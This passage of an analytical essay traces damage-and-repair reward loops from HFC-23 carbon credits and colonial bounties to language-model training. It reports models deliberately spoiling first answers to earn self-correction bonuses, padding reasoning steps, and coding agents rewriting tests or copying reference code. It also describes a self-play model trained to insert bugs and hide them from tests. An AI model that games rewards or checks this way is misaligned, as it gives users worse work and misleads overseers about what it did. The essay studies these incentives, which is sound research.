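According to the UNFCCC, regulators later considered a rate of 1.0%, or a higher rate such as 1.2% for plants that also burned waste from production lines outside the scheme. Even 1.0% would give the best plants a slight incentive to produce more waste, since the lowest rate reported under the CDM was 0.9%.

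Meanwhile, the CDM's board suspended the rules for HFC-23 in November 2010, so no new project could register and existing ones could not renew their right to earn credits. Carr (2010) reports in *CDM Watch Turns Focus to Curb HFC-Credit Supply Before 2013* that the European Union proposed on 25 November to ban HFC credits from its own carbon market. The EU adopted restrictions the following June. A ban of this kind takes away an important buyer but leaves the baseline and the task unchanged. It lowers the reward for destroying any HFC-23, including gas that a plant would have produced anyway, so a factory that can't sell its credits may go back to letting the gas escape.

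That possibility is central to an objection by Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*. He models a company that starts a polluting project only because it expects credits for cleaning up the pollution. The regulator would like to refuse the credits, but once the project is running, the company will release the gas if it doesn't get them. Paying is then better for the climate, and the company knows it. Calel concludes that a lower cap isn't enough, because the regulator can't credibly promise to withhold credits. The suspension and the European ban count somewhat against this, since authorities did restrict the payments, but they acted after the 19 projects had received more than 200 million credits.

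Calel proposes instead paying for destruction directly through an international fund, as Schneider had also suggested. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* similarly proposes basing payment on the actual cost of controlling the gas, at all plants in all countries. If a fund covers only the cost of destruction, operators can't profit from producing extra waste. They don't profit from burning the gas either, so they need a legal duty to do it or a small payment on top. For new plants, the UNFCCC paper also lists the option of giving the credits to someone other than the operator. The operator, who can increase the waste, would then earn nothing from destroying it unless the recipient shared the money.

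### Bounties on rats and cobras

Older stories about bounties have the same structure but are less well documented. In 1902, the French authorities in Hanoi offered one cent for each rat killed and accepted its tail as proof. The historian Michael G. Vann's *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003) discusses the episode. In the familiar version, which the trivia site FunFactz repeats, catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. Farming rats and then killing them is a damage-and-repair loop, like making extra HFC-23 to burn. Releasing a rat without its tail is closer to hiding dirt under a rug, because the officials pay for a rat that is still alive. In a better-known story, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a British bounty. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after it in 2001, but The Juggernaut's *The Cobra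 Effect and the Colonial Gaze* and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) both report little evidence that it happened.

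## Language models rewarded for correcting errors

A language model can cause damage and repair it within one conversation by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. If its training rewards the improvement, the model can get more reward by starting with a poor answer, much as a factory that sold credits for burning HFC-23 could make more money by producing extra HFC-23 to burn.

Developers have good reason to reward improvement, because models are often bad at checking their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems at the first attempt. When they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to try again, its score fell to 41.4%, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

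Their remedy, SCoRe, trains the model on pairs of attempts. A checker gives each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus:

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers, and α (alpha) sets the size of the bonus. Kumar and colleagues say α should ideally be larger than 1, and they used 10 for both maths and code. The table shows the total reward for the two answers, including the bonus.

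| First answer | Second answer | Own scores | Bonus | Total if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | α | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −α | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that maximised this total would do better to fail first whenever α is greater than 1, because 1 + α is then greater than 2. It would not need to be certain of succeeding at the second attempt. After training with SCoRe, Gemini solved 60% of the maths problems at the first attempt, and its average total over both attempts was about 1.7. If it had deliberately failed every first attempt and then solved the same 60% at the second, its average would have been 6.6.

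### Which answer the bonus trains

In SCoRe itself, the bonus does not affect the training of the first answer. Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix that they trained each answer only on its immediate reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor between the answers to 0. Training on the first answer therefore uses only $r_1$, so a wrong first answer loses a point that the later bonus does not offset.

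With a discount factor γ above 0, the first answer would also get credit for the second answer's reward. Its return would be 1 + γ if both answers were right and γ(1 + α) if only the second was, so failing first would have the higher return whenever α is greater than 1/γ. Kumar and colleagues report one such test, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. That α is below the threshold of 1.25, so failing first was not rewarded over being right twice, but the model didn't learn to correct itself either. At γ = 0.8 and α = 10, failing first would return 8.8 and being right twice only 1.8. Using SCoRe's bonus formula but training both answers on the total reward would recreate the problem that SCoRe avoids.

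This bonus can fail even though it is a signed-change reward, which subtracts 10 points for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Penalties of that kind kept the loop from producing a net gain in the running example, but there the agent started beside a clean object and lost a point when it dirtied it. A language model starts with no answer, so the program has nothing to compare the first answer with. The bonus, which is added to the two scores, therefore counts only from the second answer, and a wrong first answer loses only the point that a right one would have earned.

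A designer could close this gap by adding a bonus of α$r_1$ for the first answer. The two bonuses then add up to α$r_2$, because the $r_1$ terms cancel, as the middle terms do in potential-based shaping. With α = 10, a model receives a total reward of 12 if both answers are right and 11 if only the second is.

This also removes the preference for correction that the bonus was meant to create. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on two successive answers without special measures, it learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy can score as well as learning to correct mistakes. If the total reward is higher for correcting a mistake than for being right at once, the model has an incentive to get its first answer wrong.

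SCoRe avoids the conflict by applying the bonus only to the second answer. By then $r_1$ is fixed, so the bonus can't change which second answer is best, though it does change how much each case counts in training. A second answer earns 11 points for correcting a wrong first answer and 1 for keeping a right one.

### SCoRe's safeguards and results

Training has two stages. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers, applies the bonus, and penalises drift much less. Kumar and colleagues designed these stages to keep the model from learning never to change its answer. The first stage also protects against deliberate failure, because the model can't start giving bad first answers if they have to stay close to the original model's.

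The table shows the results on maths problems, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on short programming tasks, with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Code, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
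| Code, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, most of the benefit came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 percentage points, while the share it corrected rose by only 1.2. In programming, it did learn to correct more wrong answers.

Neither result suggests that the model was failing on purpose. The best evidence comes from comparing maths runs with and without the bonus. The first answer was right 60.0% of the time in both, and the second was right 64.4% of the time with the bonus and 62.6% without it. In programming, the first answers scored 1.3 points lower than the original model's, but this drop is small, and Kumar and colleagues report no programming run without the bonus for comparison.

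A model can raise the main measure in this research, the gain from the first answer to the second, by starting with a worse answer. The bonus has the same weakness. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) argues that training should maximise the accuracy of both answers, since a model should ideally need no correction. It also reports that SCoRe-style training collapsed in small models, and that the penalty for drift in their first answers grew uncontrollably. It attributes this to small models having little ability to correct themselves, so the drift is not evidence that they were making their first answers worse to earn a reward.

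### Models that spoiled their first answers

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports a clear case of this behaviour. It trains a model to look at a chart, write code that would draw it, and then try to improve that code. When the training included a self-correction bonus of 0.1, the model exploited it by "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs".

This happened under full-trajectory optimisation, which trains the model on the whole exchange. The arithmetic implies that this kind of training can cause trouble, but a bonus of 0.1 would be far too small to do so if the first version also earned its full score. However, the experiments varied how much the first version's score counted. If it counts g times as much as the second version's, and the bonus has the same form as SCoRe's, failing first earns more reward than succeeding both times whenever the bonus factor is larger than g. A very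 small bonus is therefore enough when the first version's score counts for almost nothing.

The poor first versions appeared when the bonus was introduced, which matters for the definition of a damage-and-repair loop. A bad draft doesn't break anything that already existed, but it gives the reader something worse than the model could have written. If the second version was no better than what the model would have produced without first writing a bad draft, the case meets all five conditions. *MM-ReCoder* gives no rate for this behavior, so it shows that a model can learn it but not how often or how quickly.

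The other training schemes the paper compares show how hard it is to avoid both failures. When half the training examples asked for a single version with no correction, the model repeated its first version in 63% of cases, and the average improvement was 0.05%. A scheme in which attempts at correction share the same first version produced strong self-correction but slightly lower scores overall. The final method first trains only the second version, then the whole exchange.

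Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) mention a second case in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge the argument and then answer again. The model is rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer, and they note that it could therefore make its first answer worse so that it always has something to correct. They say this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but not how often it occurred or which version of the reward led to it.

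The weights in the final reward leave little room for failing on purpose. A model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer, and 0.4 for correctly judging the opposing argument, for a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the opposing argument are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 points. The total is again 2.4, so failing on purpose at best breaks even. If the first answer is wrong but the opposing argument contains the right one, a right final answer earns only 1 point and the total is 1.4.

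Abbasloo and Cheng also tested a variant that does reward failing first. It halves the reward for the first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself without help. A model then earns 1.9 for being right throughout and 2.7 for failing first and recovering without help. The model's first answers were still right 70.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% under the final reward. Each version was trained only once and measured after 150 steps, so the result doesn't rule out the exploit, but it does show that a model can have an incentive without acting on it.

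One likely reason is that a model gains from the exploit only if it fails on questions it could have answered and then gives the right answer it held back. A model that starts failing at random loses points at first, because the models trained with the final reward reached the right answer only about 4% of the time when the first answer and the argument against it were both wrong. The training questions also gave the model many real mistakes to correct, since Abbasloo and Cheng kept only those that the original model got right between 5% and 60% of the time. A model that already makes many mistakes may have little reason to make more, just as a robot in a dirty room has little reason to make more dirt.

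As a check on the final reward, they compared first answers across several kinds of training. One model was trained only to answer correctly, so it gained no reward from getting a first answer wrong. Averaged over nine sets of test questions, the self-arguing version of Qwen3-8B got 55.6% of first answers right, and the accuracy-only version got 54.1%. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%. Neither comparison suggests that the self-arguing model had learned to give worse first answers.

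Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe, again with α = 10. Qwen's first answers did well, at 55.3% correct, but Gemma's reached only 32.9%, about 4 points below the accuracy-only version. The results varied a good deal between training runs. A simpler explanation for Gemma's low score than deliberate failure is that SCoRe's first stage keeps first answers near the original model's for half of the training, and the original Gemma got only 27.0% right.

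### Rewards for steps and for progress

Some training programs score each step of a model's reasoning rather than only the whole answer. The score usually comes from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to judge steps. Models trained this way might insert errors and then correct them, since the correction is itself a good step.

Whether this increases the reward depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose a good step, including a correction, scores 1 and a bad one scores 0. If the program takes the average, three good steps score 1, and adding an error and its correction lowers the average to 0.8. If the program takes the sum, the same addition raises the total from 3 to 4. But adding any other good step would raise the total just as much, so padding the answer with good steps is easier than making an error and correcting it.

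The exploits that researchers report fit this reasoning. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models padded the ends of their solutions with unrelated problems that they had already solved. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps and the reward rose together. Under another reward scheme, models instead put the whole solution into a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that wrote one enormous step or none at all, and one training run that collapsed at training step 365. These are all reward hacking, but none involves making an error in order to correct it.

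A "progress" reward scores each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. This is a signed-change reward, so an error and its correction cancel out unless the program ignores decreases. SCoRe's bonus, which its designers also describe as rewarding progress, penalizes decreases but does not use an estimate from before the first answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, recommends as another safeguard that extra rewards for desirable behaviour be given only when the answer is correct. In one of the book's training runs, these rewards were added to the reward for a correct answer without that condition. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell.

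Rewarding good habits only when the final answer is correct stops a model from collecting points for them while getting the answer wrong, but it would not stop the model from making mistakes in order to fix them. If a correct final answer earns 1 point and a visible correction earns an extra 0.2, a model that makes a mistake and fixes it meets the condition and gets 1.2, while a model that makes no mistake gets 1.

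*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests penalising faults in the reasoning as well as in the result. It focuses on models that guess an answer and then check it, and conjectures that this is a sensible strategy when only the final answer earns points. If the penalty for each error exceeded the reward for correcting it, models would also lose points overall by making errors deliberately and correcting them. But a model that admits and corrects an honest mistake would lose points too, and could do better by hiding it.

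### Rewards for fixing code

Language models that edit and run software, called coding agents, spend much of their time fixing bugs. In a typical training task, the agent gets a program with a known bug and a set of tests. Some tests fail at the start and should pass after the fix, while the others already pass and should keep passing. The agent earns a single reward at the end if all the tests pass, so it gets nothing extra for breaking something and repairing it along the way.

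Rewarding each repair changes the incentive. Suppose an agent maintains a program for months and earns a point whenever a failing test passes or somebody closes a bug report. It can break a working function, report the fault and fix it. It could also write careless code and wait for bug reports, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary bad work. Rewarding the agent only for fixing tests that were failing before it started would prevent the first trick, but the list of tests would go out of date over the months, and each update could include failures the agent had caused.

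Published reports of cheating by coding agents mostly concern other behavior, such as rewriting tests, rather than breaking things and then repairing them. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The researchers allowed the models to edit the tests but didn't suggest it. In the first ten or so training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests but usually wrote checks that their own code failed. They then went back to honest attempts. After about 25 steps, unable to earn more that way, they tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded.

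*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model often copied the slow reference program it was supposed to replace. A stronger model rewrote the easy parts and left the difficult ones unchanged. The proposed explanation is that when a task is too hard, a cheating answer may be the only one that earns any reward, so training strongly reinforces it.

These cases show that coding models find ways to earn rewards without doing the work. They are not evidence of damage-and-repair loops, because the models repaired nothing. None of these studies reports a coding agent that broke working code to earn a reward for fixing it. The test-rewriting case suggests that this absence may not last, since a model that gives up an exploit early in training may return to it later.

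### Training a model to insert bugs

To create practice problems without needing people to write them, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use one language model in two roles. In the first role, the model deliberately inserts a bug into a real program, and in the second, it tries to repair the bug.

The bug-inserting role must supply the change that causes the bug, a way to run the tests, and a second change that weakens the tests so they no longer detect the bug. An automatic check then confirms that the original program passes its tests and that enough of them fail once the bug is inserted. It also reverts each changed file in turn to confirm that every one contributes to the bug. The repairing role receives the faulty program and the tests that were removed or weakened, and must make all the tests pass.

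A repair earns 1 point if all the tests pass and loses 1 otherwise. The reward for inserting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is therefore highest for a bug that the model can repair, but only rarely. It is about 0.78 if one repair attempt in eight succeeds and 0.1 if half succeed.

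Although both roles belong to the same model, they have little to gain from cooperating by making easy bugs. Each repair attempt earns 2s − 1 on average, so for any bug that the model can sometimes repair, the two rewards add up to only 0.2s, which is at most 0.2 points, and the training program decides how many bugs the model has to make. The roles also learn from separate rewards, so the one that inserts bugs loses points when repairs become easier.

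Wei and colleagues' training raised the share of real software problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved by 10.4 percentage points on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The training worked better than training on problems that people had written or selected. A version trained only to insert bugs got worse at solving problems, and one trained only to repair bugs from earlier runs improved less than the version trained on both. This is damage followed by repair, but it fails the last of the five conditions because the model ends up better at repairing software than before.

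The bugs stay out of real programs because the model works on copies inside containers, which are isolated environments holding a program and everything it needs to run. Each bug is stored as a list of changes, which the training system applies to a fresh copy of the original code for every attempt. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the model gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the record of earlier versions, where the model could otherwise look up the correct code. Failed repairs can become new practice bugs, but only once, and these also stay in the containers.

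The trained model does leave the containers, and it has practised introducing faults and hiding them from tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable or misleading code, and call for careful isolation and responsible deployment. In training, the model inserts bugs only when instructed to, and an ordinary user would not give it those instructions. However, the benchmarks measure how many known problems the model solves, so they would not reveal a new fault that their tests don't cover.
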